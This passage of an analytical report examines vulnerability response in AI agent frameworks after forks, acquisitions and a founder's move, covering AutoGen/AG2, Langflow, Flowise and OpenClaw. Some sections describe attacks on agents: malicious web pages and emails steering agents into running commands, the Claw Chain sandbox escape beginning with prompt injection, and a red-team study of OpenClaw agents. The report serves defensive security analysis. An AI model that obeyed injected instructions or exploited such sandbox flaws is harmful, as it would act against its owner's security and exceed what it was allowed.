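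Developers who pin the version number avoid such surprises, but they also stop receiving fixes. More recent figures from pepy.tech's *pyautogen* show that during one quarter, AG2's versions 0.3.0, 0.9 and 0.5.3 made up 54% of all pyautogen downloads, and Microsoft's 0.10.0 only 13%. These figures include automated downloads.

The 2024 problem is now reversed for everyone still on those AG2 versions. AG2's developers know the code but apparently cannot publish a fix as pyautogen. Microsoft can, but it would have to release a competitor's code to do so.

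### Advisories filed under one name

A vulnerability scanner compares the names and versions of installed packages with a list of security advisories. This works well when one name always refers to the same code. After a split like AutoGen's, an accurate advisory for one package can fail to cover identical code published under another name.

Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting autogen package* (3 October 2024), an early example, describes a default setting that left code execution on when a developer had not asked for it. Snyk filed the flaw under autogen and advised users to upgrade to 0.3.0b1, a version from the AG2 fork. Developers who did so got the fix, but also moved from Microsoft's code to AG2's and from the MIT licence to Apache 2.0. The entry did not mention pyautogen or Microsoft's new autogen-agentchat, so developers could not tell from it whether those packages needed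 the same fix.

A flaw from 2026 shows the problem more clearly. AG2 stored some data on disk with a library called diskcache, which can run code hidden in the files it reads. An attacker who could change files in the cache folder could take control of the program. AG2 fixed this in version 0.12.0 on 17 April 2026 by making disk storage optional. A week later, the security company Aikido published two entries for the flaw. One covers ag2 from 0.3.2b2 to 0.11.5 (Aikido, 2026), and the other covers autogen from 0.9.2 to 0.11.5, the versions that fetched a matching copy of ag2 (Aikido, 2026).

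Neither entry mentions pyautogen, but ag2 0.9 was only an alias, so the vulnerable code for that version was in pyautogen 0.9. A scanner that used these two entries would warn a developer who had installed ag2 0.9 but not one who had installed pyautogen 0.9 directly, even though both were running the same code. Other databases may have a separate entry for pyautogen.

If this second developer hears about the flaw anyway and tries to upgrade to 0.12.0, the upgrade fails because pyautogen has no such version. The newest pyautogen, 0.10.0, installs Microsoft's incompatible framework. Upgrading to the newest ag2 also fails, because AG2 removed the old framework from that package in version 1.0, released on 27 July 2026. The developer has to switch to a different package, but AG2's own pages conflict on which one. Wang and Wu (2026) recommend ag2-classic in *ag2 1.3.4*, but according to the autogen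 page, autogen is the package for the original framework.

Version numbers add to the confusion because both projects continued numbering from the same point. "AutoGen 0.5.3" could mean AG2's release of 13 December 2024 or the release that AutoGen (2025) dates to 17 April 2025, which contains different software. If a bug report or advisory gives only the project's old name and a version number, readers may check the wrong release. Makers of related tools have also had to adapt. OpenInference (2026), which provides monitoring software, has deprecated its "AutoGen" package in favour of one named after AG2.

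None of this requires bad faith from AG2, Microsoft, Snyk or Aikido. The most useful remedy would be for whoever writes an advisory after a fork to check every package that ever contained the code and list each separately, with its own affected versions and upgrade instructions.

### What maintenance mode promises

Microsoft (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that it was combining two of its toolkits, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, in a new product called Microsoft Agent Framework. AutoGen went into maintenance mode, which usually means a company keeps repairing software but stops adding to it. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu promised that AutoGen would "continue to receive critical bug fixes and security patches". VentureBeat quoted Microsoft making a similar promise that also covered stability updates.

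The promise weakened in 2026. By April, Microsoft had released version 1.0 of Agent Framework with a commitment to long-term support. A later Microsoft copy of AutoGen's front page describes the older project as "community managed going forward" and no longer mentions security patches. In late 2024, Sweet had objected to Saplin's similar phrase, "maintained by community", because it "implies it being abandoned". Users who read only the October announcement could reasonably believe Microsoft still guarantees fixes.

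AutoGen's developers have continued to do some security work, and in March 2026 they merged a change that lets it load certain components only from trusted modules. But in May the newest version of autogen-agentchat on the registry was still 0.7.5, from the previous September. That version requires exactly version 0.7.5 of AutoGen's core package, so a fix to the core would not reach its users until Microsoft released both packages again. Users of Anthropic's Postgres server had the same problem.

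Microsoft (2026) disclosed a more serious problem in June, in AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for building agents. If a browsing agent opened a malicious web page, the page could reach a local MCP connection and start programs on the user's machine. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution*, Microsoft fixed the flaw before the affected code reached any PyPI release. That is a good result for software in maintenance mode, but Microsoft's own researchers found the flaw, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would handle an outsider's report.

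AG2 makes a clearer promise for the original framework. It states on its page for autogen that the package receives only security and critical bug fixes, but gives no end date or response time. As of November 2026, the latest version was from 30 June, which may only mean that nothing urgent had needed fixing.

AG2 had promoted itself to AutoGen users as a way to avoid Microsoft's rewrite, saying that it "prioritizes full backward compatibility". AG2 then did its own rewrite, which Wang and Wu say is "not a drop-in upgrade". Both sides now put most of their effort into new frameworks, and people who still use the original design depend on a promise of maintenance from whichever side they chose.

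The published advisories are too few to show which project responds faster, and neither project's timeline includes the date of the first report. Microsoft fixed the Studio flaw before release, and AG2 fixed the cache flaw a week before Aikido's entries appeared. But Aikido refers to an earlier advisory for diskcache itself, so attackers may already have known about that weakness.

Moving to agent-framework, Microsoft's recommended successor to AutoGen, has also carried risks. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub's build system. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) explains that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never used the framework.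 The first version appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and both were gone from PyPI by 21:30.

Microsoft took the project's repository offline as a precaution, and on 25 November it still had no date for restoring it (Microsoft, 2026). Its quick response is a good argument for using software with a staffed security team, but the incident is also a reason not to install new versions automatically. Developers who had pinned version 1.26.0 did not receive the malicious code, just as those who had pinned pyautogen at 0.2.35 did not receive AG2's code in 2024. Both groups then have to watch for security fixes themselves, and pyautogen's users also have to work out which package will contain them.

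## Langflow and Flowise after acquisition

Langflow and Flowise, two popular tools for building agents, have both been acquired. DataStax, a database company, bought the start-up behind Langflow in 2024, and IBM then bought DataStax. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, bought Flowise in 2025. A company that buys a project's owner usually gets the code, the package names and the people who know the code, whereas AutoGen's split left the code and the package names with different groups.

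Langflow and Flowise let users build an agent by dragging boxes onto a canvas and connecting them with lines. Each box is a step, such as "read the email", "ask the model" or "save the attachment". A server runs the resulting diagram, called a flow, whenever a request arrives. The server also holds the keys for models, databases and other services the flow uses.

Langflow and Flowise often run on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. If such a server lacks a security check, an attacker can exploit it without prompt injection.

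### What the buyers promised

DataStax announced on 4 April 2024 that it would buy Logspace, the start-up that created Langflow. The Langflow team would keep working independently and focus on development and community, according to Constellation Research's *DataStax acquires Logspace and its Langflow platform* (2024). On 25 February 2025, IBM (2025) announced plans to buy DataStax and said it would "continue to support, engage, and innovate with" Langflow and other open-source projects. IBM completed the purchase by late May, as DBTA's *IBM Officially Closes Acquisition of DataStax* reported.

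Workday (2025) announced on 14 August 2025 that it was buying Flowise. TechIntelPro quotes Workday's chief technology officer, Peter Bailis, on "investing in its open-source foundation". Flowise told its users that joining Workday would let it "double down on this momentum". Statements like these gave users little to hold either buyer to, because they included no deadline for answering vulnerability reports and no minimum period of maintenance.

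Acquisition can be the most complete form of corporate capture because the buyer gains control of a project's direction, staff and release rights together. A company that only hires a founder, as OpenAI did with OpenClaw's, does not automatically get all three. But Langflow and Flowise each already belonged to a single company before they were bought. Langflow had 378 contributors by June 2026 (The Stack, 2026), but the company that created it was also its main maintainer. The buyers therefore replaced a small owner with a large one rather than taking the projects from a community. This change could make vulnerability response better or worse.

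### Three missing checks

Each box in a Langflow flow is a small Python program that any logged-in user can edit and run on the server, so the login is the main protection against outsiders.

In CVE-2025-3248, Langflow's tool for checking Python code ran parts of that code without requiring the sender to log in. In CVE-2026-33017, a visitor with a public link could submit a flow containing their own code, and Langflow would run it instead of the saved one. In CVE-2025-59528, Flowise ran the settings for an MCP server as JavaScript without checking that they contained only settings.

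All three flaws let an attacker take over the server and read its keys. Flowise noted in its advisory that an attacker needed an API token for the Flowise server, which made that flaw somewhat harder to exploit.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and federal civilian agencies must deal with each entry by a deadline.

| | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 |
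|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at the time | DataStax, with IBM's purchase pending | IBM | Workday |
| Reported | 22 February 2025 | 25 February 2026 | Before 15 September 2025 |
| Fix merged | 5 March 2025 | 10 March 2026 | By September 2025 |
| Fixed version released | 31 March 2025 (1.3.0) | Between 26 March and 14 April 2026 (1.9.0) | By September 2025 (3.0.6) |
| Flaw disclosed | 7 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 15 September 2025 |
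| First observed attack | 10 April 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 6 April 2026 |
| Entry in CISA's catalogue | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 | None by 8 April 2026 |
| Report to fixed version | 37 days | 29 to 48 days | Unknown |
| Fixed version to first observed attack | 10 days | The attack came first | More than six months |

The dates when the Langflow flaws were reported and fixed come from the people who found them, Sunkavally (2025), writing for the security company Horizon3 in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and the researcher Aviral Srivastava, writing on HackerNoon. Other accounts differ by a day on some dates. For example, The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) puts Srivastava's report on 26 February. The first known attacks were detected mostly on decoy servers that security companies run to catch attacks, so real victims could have been attacked earlier.

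### Langflow's fixes waited for a release

Langflow's maintainers merged a fix for CVE-2025-3248 within 11 days of the report, but users waited another 26 days for a version that contained it. In 2026, the maintainers merged the fix for CVE-2026-33017 on the day they first answered Srivastava, 13 days after the report. They took at least 16 more days to release it in a regular version, and until then only development versions had it.

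The advisory appeared in GitHub's public database on the evening of 17 March, before the release that fixed the flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack on its decoy servers 20 hours later. Within another five hours, an attacker was collecting the settings where Langflow servers usually keep model keys and database passwords. Even someone who installed every official release on the day it appeared would have been vulnerable.

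Sysdig thinks the attackers built their exploits from the advisory alone, but they may also have used an earlier description of the flaw. Levin (2026) described it and outlined the necessary request in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* on 10 February, five weeks before the advisory. Levin wrote as if Langflow had already fixed the flaw.

Updating gave some users false confidence. Langflow's release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix for CVE-2026-33017, and two major vulnerability databases listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan, of the security company JFrog, couldn't find the fix in the code, so they ran a public exploit against 1.8.2 and took control of the server (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Shortly before, a user had asked for a Docker image of 1.8.2 in order to upgrade, and the project had supplied one. The maintainers quickly corrected GitHub's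 database after the two researchers told them about the error.

On 25 March, CISA gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fixes, but no official release contained a fix at that point. Agencies could install a development version, block access to public flows or stop using Langflow.

The same feature needed another repair later. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes a flaw that let visitors run their own code through a public flow in versions before 1.9.2. The first repair probably left another way to exploit the feature, since Engelberg and Ouzan had found that the public exploit failed against a development version of 1.9.0. However, the new record may partly duplicate the earlier one.

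### Flowise had a fix that some users did not install

Flowise's users had much more time. Flowise published its advisory in September 2025, and the security company VulnCheck saw the first attack more than six months later. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes VulnCheck's estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet at that point.

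VulnCheck counted all publicly reachable servers, whichever version they ran, although Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes them all as unpatched. Flowise's fix was available in time to protect these servers, and some owners had surely installed it by then, but nobody knows how many. The observed attacks came from a single internet address, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Organisations take a median of about 20 days to deploy a patch, according to Sysdig, and probably take longer for tools like these. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that teams put Langflow, Flowise and similar tools on public addresses to show a flow to colleagues, and that "nobody owns patching them". The person who set up the server may have changed jobs or forgotten about it. That person has in effect abandoned the installation, even though the project still has active maintainers, and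 hiring more developers at IBM or Workday would not get it patched.

A project's owner can still influence how fast people update. As Ullrich (2025) pointed out in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, Langflow's notes for version 1.3.0 listed the fix for CVE-2025-3248 among many others as "auth current user on code validation". The notes did not mention a major vulnerability, so even an administrator who read them carefully would have had little reason to hurry. The first attack came ten days after the release.

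Safe defaults matter because they protect people who never read release notes. Langflow 1.3.0 required a login to use the code-checking tool, but by default Langflow gave an administrator's token to anyone who requested one. The fix therefore did almost nothing for servers unless their owners had turned on proper logins.

Srivastava's advisory described this automatic login in March 2026. On 2 July, 15 months after version 1.3.0, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced that version 1.10.1 fixed a flaw that let attackers combine automatic login with the code-checking tool. By 17 July, CISA had classed this new flaw, CVE-2026-9198, as actively exploited, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198*. CISA added it to its catalogue on 4 August and gave agencies three days to act. IBM listed no workaround, but turning off automatic login would presumably have stopped the attack, since only servers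 that used it were affected.

### Did a large owner improve vulnerability response?

Supporters of acquisitions expect a large company to bring security staff and firm deadlines, and Horizon3's experience in 2025 gives them some support. Its researchers reported CVE-2025-3248 through GitHub's private form and got no reply. They opened a public issue asking the maintainers to look, then tried DataStax through HackerOne and by email. DataStax acknowledged the report on 26 February, four days after the first attempt. If Langflow had been an independent project with an unresponsive maintainer, the researchers would have had nobody else to contact.

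DataStax's formal process added little, however. HackerOne assessed the report on 17 March, 12 days after the maintainers merged the fix. Sunkavally also writes that Horizon3 noticed the suspicious code within minutes of opening the source. The flaw dated from Langflow's earliest versions, so DataStax inherited it, but then owned Langflow for most of a year without fixing it.

The handling of vulnerability reports was not clearly better in IBM's first year. Srivastava waited two weeks for a reply and sent several reminders. After merging the fix, the maintainers closed the advisory without publishing it, which would have meant no CVE and no automatic alerts to developers. They reopened and published the advisory after Srivastava explained this. The maintainer responsible admitted that the security process was new to them, but IBM had owned the project for about nine months and has long experience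 of handling vulnerabilities in its own products.

The security company Tenable tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February 2026 about CVE-2026-5027, a path flaw in Langflow's file uploads that closely resembles the attachment flaw in the invoice example. SecurityWeek reports that Tenable published the flaw on 27 March after these attempts failed. VulnCheck announced on 9 June that attackers were using it.

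Sources disagree about whether and when the flaw was fixed. In June, The Hacker News (2026) still described it as unpatched. The Stack reported that version 1.9.0 fixed it and that the maintainers had taken six months. But WingetGUI's *Langflow.Langflow* shows that 1.9.0 was available by 14 April, about three months after Tenable's first message. If that version contained the fix, users had almost two months to install it before the reported attacks, but some specialist journalists did not know about it.

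IBM's handling of Langflow advisories has improved. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-7524* shows that IBM was publishing its own by May 2026. It published a bulletin on automatic login on 2 July and another on hard-coded passwords on 14 July (IBM, 2026). Both name the affected versions and the version to install. In 2025, by contrast, Horizon3 had to arrange a CVE itself. It asked MITRE for one on 10 March, still had no number three weeks later, and then got one from VulnCheck within a day.

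Action1's *CVE-2026-8446* lists 16 high-severity flaws in Langflow versions up to 1.10.3. That is a worrying number for software that holds so many keys, but publishing the flaws is better than fixing them silently. IBM's advisories are the best evidence that a large owner helps, although IBM took about a year to start publishing them.

### Did the buyers neglect the free versions?

Langflow's public record gives little support to critics' fear that a buyer will move maintainers to paid products and leave the free one to decay. Its developers released version 1.9 by mid-April 2026 and had reached 1.13 by early November, according to Langflow. Version 1.9.0 still had the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could fork it. Flowise also kept publishing releases under Workday, including version 3.1.1 in March 2026, as BestHub's *Critical Flowise Flaw Enables Hackers to Compromise Thousands of AI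 Workflows* notes.

On 9 April 2026, DataStax closed its hosted version of Langflow and suggested that customers use the open-source version, according to its *Astra DB Serverless release notes*. This created a security risk because customers who started running their own servers also became responsible for updating them. Attacks on CVE-2026-33017 had begun three weeks earlier.

Frequent releases are only a rough sign of how much work a project gets, and a poor sign of who does it. The notes for *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.9.4* credit several developers by username without naming their employers. One change updates support for IBM's models, which is routine for a tool that connects to many companies' models. The notes don't show whether IBM has moved Langflow's original developers to other work.

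These cases are too few to show whether ownership made a difference. The maintainers merged a fix 11 days after the report under DataStax and 13 days after under IBM, but that is only one flaw under each owner. Horizon3 had also pressed harder, contacting them through four channels in five days. Logspace's time provides no good baseline either, because Sunkavally considers the critical Langflow vulnerabilities reported earlier to be questionable.

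Langflow also became a much bigger target. The internet-scanning company Censys found just over 500 exposed servers in April 2025 and about 7,000 in June 2026. Any owner would have faced more reports and more attackers. Workday had owned Flowise for only a month when the advisory appeared, so the original team probably deserves most of the credit for that fix.

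## OpenClaw after its founder joined OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, but did not buy the project. Unlike the buyers of Langflow and Flowise, OpenAI therefore did not automatically gain the package names or release accounts. Steinberger promised to move OpenClaw to an independent foundation, which launched in July. He has only partly left the project, since he still makes its technical decisions while working at OpenAI.

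### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger started OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the first commit was on 25 November 2025, and less than three months later the project had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. The project was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reports that it drew two million visitors in its busiest week.

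In mid-February, Steinberger announced his move on his personal site, steipete.me. He had spent 13 years building one company and did not want to build another. He wanted to make an agent "that even my mum can use", and he needed the newest models and research to do it. He wrote that OpenAI, which already sponsored OpenClaw, had made strong commitments to let him spend time on the project.

The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, launched on 8 July, almost five months after Steinberger promised it. Banking caused at least part of the delay. According to *OpenClaw Foundation*, notes on a talk he gave in April, the foundation was almost operational by then but was waiting for its US banking to be sorted out. It had at least one employee by early May. Until the launch, users who worried about OpenAI's influence had little more than Steinberger's word that the project would be independent.

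According to the launch announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones" (OpenClaw). Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements shared between the two organisations' products. He was still at OpenAI in late October, when Cawley (2026) reported his claim to have used $10 million worth of AI tokens in a single month, at the company's expense.

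For vulnerability response, a partial departure is much better than a complete one. OpenClaw's founder, who knows its design best, still answers questions and can approve fixes. But his salary and much of his time now depend on OpenAI, which has its own agent products, and OpenClaw's users have no say if OpenAI gives him other work.

### 1,309 reports in 111 days

In early May, Steinberger published figures covering the project's private security reports and advisories on GitHub from 10 January to 30 April.

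| | All reports | Marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published as advisories | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |
| Share closed as invalid | 57% | 87% |

OpenClaw received about 12 security reports a day. According to Latent Space's *The Two Sides of OpenClaw* (2026), Steinberger said in an April talk that this was 60 times as many as curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received. curl's maintainers had ended their bug bounty in January because of a flood of plausible but worthless reports. Steinberger wrote for OpenClaw that maintainers used to stop everything else to handle a security report, but doing so "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

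He complains that many researchers want the prestige of a CVE in a famous project and give their reports the highest severity label. Maintainers rejected 87% of the reports marked critical, compared with 54% of the rest, which supports his complaint about the labels.

OpenClaw published almost five security advisories a day for nearly four months, and 14 of them were critical. An early one concerned its telephone extension, which was supposed to accept calls only from approved numbers. Fort explains in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the extension also accepted callers with no number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Fort's company, AISLE, used an AI system to find 15 of the 73 flaws published by mid-February. Fort remarked that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it.

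### Sorting reports with a written trust model

OpenClaw's maintainers dealt with the flood partly by writing down what the software is supposed to protect. Their security policy, SECURITY.md, specifies whom the agent trusts and which behaviour is intended. Under its *Security trust model*, OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, the program that connects an agent to its chat accounts. That boundary can contain one person or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message the agent shares its access to tools.

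A maintainer can then ask whether a report shows somebody crossing a boundary. In one possible report about the invoice agent, the owner tells it to write a file outside the accounts folder, and it obeys. This is intended behaviour, because the owner could write the file anyway. In a second, an email persuades the model to run a command that the owner had allowed. The maintainers would usually close this report too, because the attacker misled the model without getting past any check. In a third, a specially named attachment overwrites a file that the agent's own path check should have protected, which is a vulnerability the maintainers need to fix.

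The document helps several people reach the same decision on a report when Steinberger is busy at OpenAI, which improves continuity as well as speed.

A written security model can also lead developers to treat a flaw as more serious. In April, OpenClaw's developers twice fixed a guard that was supposed to stop the agent from changing its owner's security settings. The guard used a list of forbidden changes, but the list omitted several important settings, including those for the sandbox, according to OSV's *OpenClaw*. The developers rated this flaw medium and fixed it in version 2026.4.20. In version 2026.4.23, they fixed another flaw in the guard, which they rated high, by allowing the agent to change only a few listed settings. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable tool, but the developers reasoned that the AI model "is not a trusted principal" (OSV), so the guard had to work even if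 someone misled the model. The new approach should also hold up better over time than Roo Code's, which protects configuration files one by one, because new settings are blocked until someone chooses to allow them.

One objection is that OpenClaw's maintainers set the rules for judging its flaws. If they call a risk intended behaviour, it gets no advisory or CVE, and vulnerability scanners don't report it. The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, shows both sides of the argument. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and produced what Steinberger himself calls ugly failures. He objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox. He also points out that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, so strangers who share an agent also share its powers.

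Steinberger is right that the researchers tested a setup the project advises against. But people do put agents in group chats, and a warning in the documentation doesn't make that safer. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released in August, added shared sessions in which several people use one agent. These sessions fit the trust model only if all the participants trust one another, which many users won't consider.

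OpenClaw's public statements have also been hard to reconcile. Its security programme page states that "Nothing is out of scope" (OpenClaw), but SECURITY.md lists exclusions. The page probably means that every component is in scope, while the policy excludes certain kinds of report. The same page also states that OpenClaw by default refuses commands that are not on an approved list. By May, however, the documentation stated that the default for a single trusted user was to allow such commands. A user in that position who read only the security page would wrongly think the protection was on.

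With 12 reports a day, the maintainers could not have managed without a rule like this. It is harder to judge whether they have applied it fairly, because outsiders cannot read the 746 rejected reports. An outside reviewer could re-examine a random sample of a hundred under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many the maintainers should have accepted. Such a review would be cheap and would answer most of the objection.

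### Who can publish a release, and who does the work

Until spring 2026, Steinberger made OpenClaw's releases alone. By early May, a foundation employee was making them with him, and each release went through scripted checks and a sign-off. Steinberger described the process only briefly and did not say whether each of them could publish alone. If they could, releases could continue in his absence, but attackers would also have a second account to steal.

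The accounts seem to have moved more slowly. A June copy of the project's release instructions, awesomeskills.dev's *release-openclaw-maintainer*, still mentions "Peter-owned credential locators", which suggests that he personally controlled some of the necessary keys. According to later documentation, OpenClaw publishes its packages under the foundation's identity, with signed records of where each one came from. AutoGen's package lacked this kind of evidence when it changed hands.

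By October, OpenClaw's *Release policy* required a verified signature on every release and blocked publication if a required test failed. The policy leaves credential handling and emergency procedures to a private guide. That is sensible, but it means users cannot tell how many people could recover the accounts if Steinberger suddenly left.

Under the policy, a known vulnerability in a package that OpenClaw depends on never delays a release, and the developers ship the fix afterwards. Only known malware in a package stops publication. A new version can therefore arrive with a flaw that its developers already know about. The maintainers are probably right that holding back a release would often do more harm, since it may contain urgent fixes.

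The foundation launched with ten paid staff, six of them engineers. The others handle partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. None of the ten has a security title, and Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who leads the security programme, is not among them. The chief architect, Vincent Koc, says in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that he first got Steinberger's attention by working on security. An account in Koc's name had reported nine of the 73 flaws published by mid-February, more than anyone except AISLE.

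Volunteers, most of whom have other jobs, still do much of the daily work of sorting reports, reviewing patches and helping with releases. Companies also lend engineers. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills. Red Hat has a team that includes one of the core maintainers, Nvidia has contributed engineering time and security advice, and Microsoft works on the Windows version.

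ClawHub alone takes a lot of work to moderate. Steinberger reported in May that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated scanner had wrongly flagged. In his April talk, he said that at least 20% of contributed skills were malicious.

Some contributors have tried to fake a good reputation. OpenClaw used to display badges showing how many of a person's changes the maintainers had accepted, and Koc told GitHub that people copied other contributors' work to earn them. This was far cruder than Jia Tan's two years of building trust at XZ Utils. The maintainers now look for screenshots, tests and records of a contributor's conversation with their coding agent. Such evidence helps show that a change works, but a patient attacker could supply all of it.

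The developers have also turned some of their knowledge into automatic checks. By 15 May they had written 148 rules, each based on an earlier advisory, report or review finding, that check every proposed change for a similar mistake (OpenClaw). A new maintainer who has never heard of an old flaw would still get a warning when someone reintroduces it. This is one of the few measures in these cases that preserve what a departing maintainer knows about past attacks.

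### The faulty April releases and Claw Chain

In late April, an attempt to make OpenClaw safer disrupted some installations. Worried by recent attacks on npm packages, the developers had been moving features out of the core program and into optional plugins, so that each installation would contain less code and depend on fewer outside packages. From version 2026.4.24 onwards, some installations got stuck repairing their plugins, gateways slowed down, and connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp became unreliable. By version 2026.4.29, the problem was clearly affecting more than a few unusual installations.

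Steinberger apologised on 5 May, almost three months after joining OpenAI. He blamed the project's dependence on him as well as its code. "OpenClaw was still too founder-driven", he wrote, with too much of the release, review, packaging and support work in his hands (OpenClaw). This dependence hurt users even though he had not left the project.

Many users went back to an older version, and some of them may have lost important security fixes. The security company Cyera had found four flaws that an attacker could combine, and named them Claw Chain. The developers fixed all four in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Users who returned to 2026.4.23 kept the fixes, but those who returned to a version before 2026.4.22 lost them and may not have known, because Cyera did not describe the flaws publicly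 until 15 May.

The attack uses four flaws in OpenClaw and starts inside its sandbox, which an attacker can enter through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. Two of the flaws then expose files and credentials outside the sandbox, and a third gives the attacker the owner's control over the agent. The fourth, CVE-2026-44112, lets the attacker write files to locations that should be off limits.

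CVE-2026-44112 lets an attacker write to files outside the sandbox's permitted folders. The sandbox checks that a file is in a permitted folder and then writes to it. If the attacker changes where the path leads between those two steps, the write lands elsewhere on the machine. A developer can miss the flaw because the check and the write each look correct on their own.

The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) gives this flaw two severity scores, 9.6 and 6.3. They probably come from different versions of the CVSS scale, as with the Roo Code flaws, but a user's idea of the danger would depend heavily on which score they saw. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) also cites two counts of OpenClaw servers open to the internet, about 65,000 from one search service and 180,000 from another. Neither is a count of vulnerable machines, and both leave out agents on private laptops, which an attacker could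 reach by email.

### A month of long-term support

After the faulty releases, Steinberger promised to announce a version with long-term support (LTS) later in May. Companies usually want such a version so they can keep the same software for a year or more and receive only fixes. In July, OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduced "extended-stable" releases instead. Each month the developers pick an older version and add security and reliability fixes to it. They support it for at least a month and until the next extended-stable release comes out.

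OpenClaw's developers describe this channel as a step towards long-term support. It is useful because users get new features only after other people have found the worst bugs, and they still get security fixes. But they have to change versions every month. The project aims to fix medium-severity flaws within 90 days, so a flaw reported in one monthly version could easily still be unfixed when the next version replaces it. The channel also doesn't cover OpenClaw's phone and desktop apps.

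Later in the summer, the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high in severity, 16 medium and six low. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, reports that the developers fixed every finding that needed action, both in version 2026.8.1, also known as 2.0, and in extended-stable 2026.7.33. Users on the new extended-stable channel therefore did not have to move to version 2.0 to get the fixes.

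The auditors found no critical flaws, which is encouraging after 14 critical advisories in the first four months of the year. But several of their findings resembled earlier flaws. In some, OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another, the same general mistake as in Claw Chain. In others, a long-running task kept its permissions after the owner had withdrawn them. Fixing reported flaws one at a time had evidently not eliminated these kinds of errors, so the audit was useful even though the project already received a dozen reports a day.

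### The defaults in version 2.0

The foundation released version 2026.8.1 on 30 August and called it OpenClaw 2.0. According to Bangkila's *OpenClaw 2.0*, the developers set out to simplify the installer and rebuild the browser app, and ended up with a new major version after seven weeks and 16,000 pull requests.

The Register, a technology news site, harshly criticised OpenClaw 2.0. According to the summary in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), the release has a new sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off by default, and it stores passwords and keys in a dedicated place without encrypting them on disk.

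The complaint about the sandbox is the stronger one. Langflow's automatic login showed that many people never change a default, and those who most need a sandbox are the least likely to know they have to turn it on. Encryption would help if someone copied the disk or a backup, but it would do much less against an attacker who controls a running agent, because the agent must be able to read its own keys.

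Steinberger defends OpenClaw's defaults by saying that stricter ones drive users away. He told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience with a default that is "safe enough", and the maintainers say that users complained when they tightened access to files. If the sandbox were on by default, users who found it annoying might well switch it off, but they would at least be making a choice, which users who have never heard of it cannot do. The foundation could turn it on for new installations only, which would not break existing setups.

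### Why the foundation can't take all the credit

OpenClaw is more secure than it was in January, but much of the improvement predates the foundation or came from people outside it.

| When | Improvement | Who contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 25–30 January | Fixes for three serious flaws | The project, before Steinberger's move |
| By mid-February | More than 40 fixes, a security adviser, malware scans of skills | The project, AISLE and other researchers, VirusTotal |
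| April | Fixes for Claw Chain | The project, after Cyera's research |
| By early May | A written trust model and a second person making releases | Steinberger, volunteers, a foundation employee |
| By September | Fixes for the audit's findings | The project, after an audit through OpenAI's programme |

OpenClaw's security was already improving before its founder joined OpenAI. SecurityWeek reports that on 29 January the developers patched a flaw that let an attacker take over a machine after a single click, three days before the people who found it published it. When researchers found that the fix was incomplete, the developers added another in the next version, 2026.1.30. They did this while the project had no foundation and its founder had no employer. By mid-February, the blog jcmunera.pages.dev, which had earlier criticized OpenClaw's security harshly, considered the appointment of O'Reilly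 the most important improvement. That appointment also came before the move.

OpenClaw also benefited from wide attention. Few projects have a security company competing to be their largest source of vulnerability reports, or engineers on loan from several of the biggest technology companies. A less famous project might get neither, even if it copied the foundation's structure exactly.

Steinberger says that incoming reports had fallen significantly by the end of April because the developers had hardened the whole system. This is plausible, though researchers may also have found the easy flaws first, or stopped sending reports that the developers would reject under the trust model. The foundation had barely begun to hire, so none of these explanations depends much on it.

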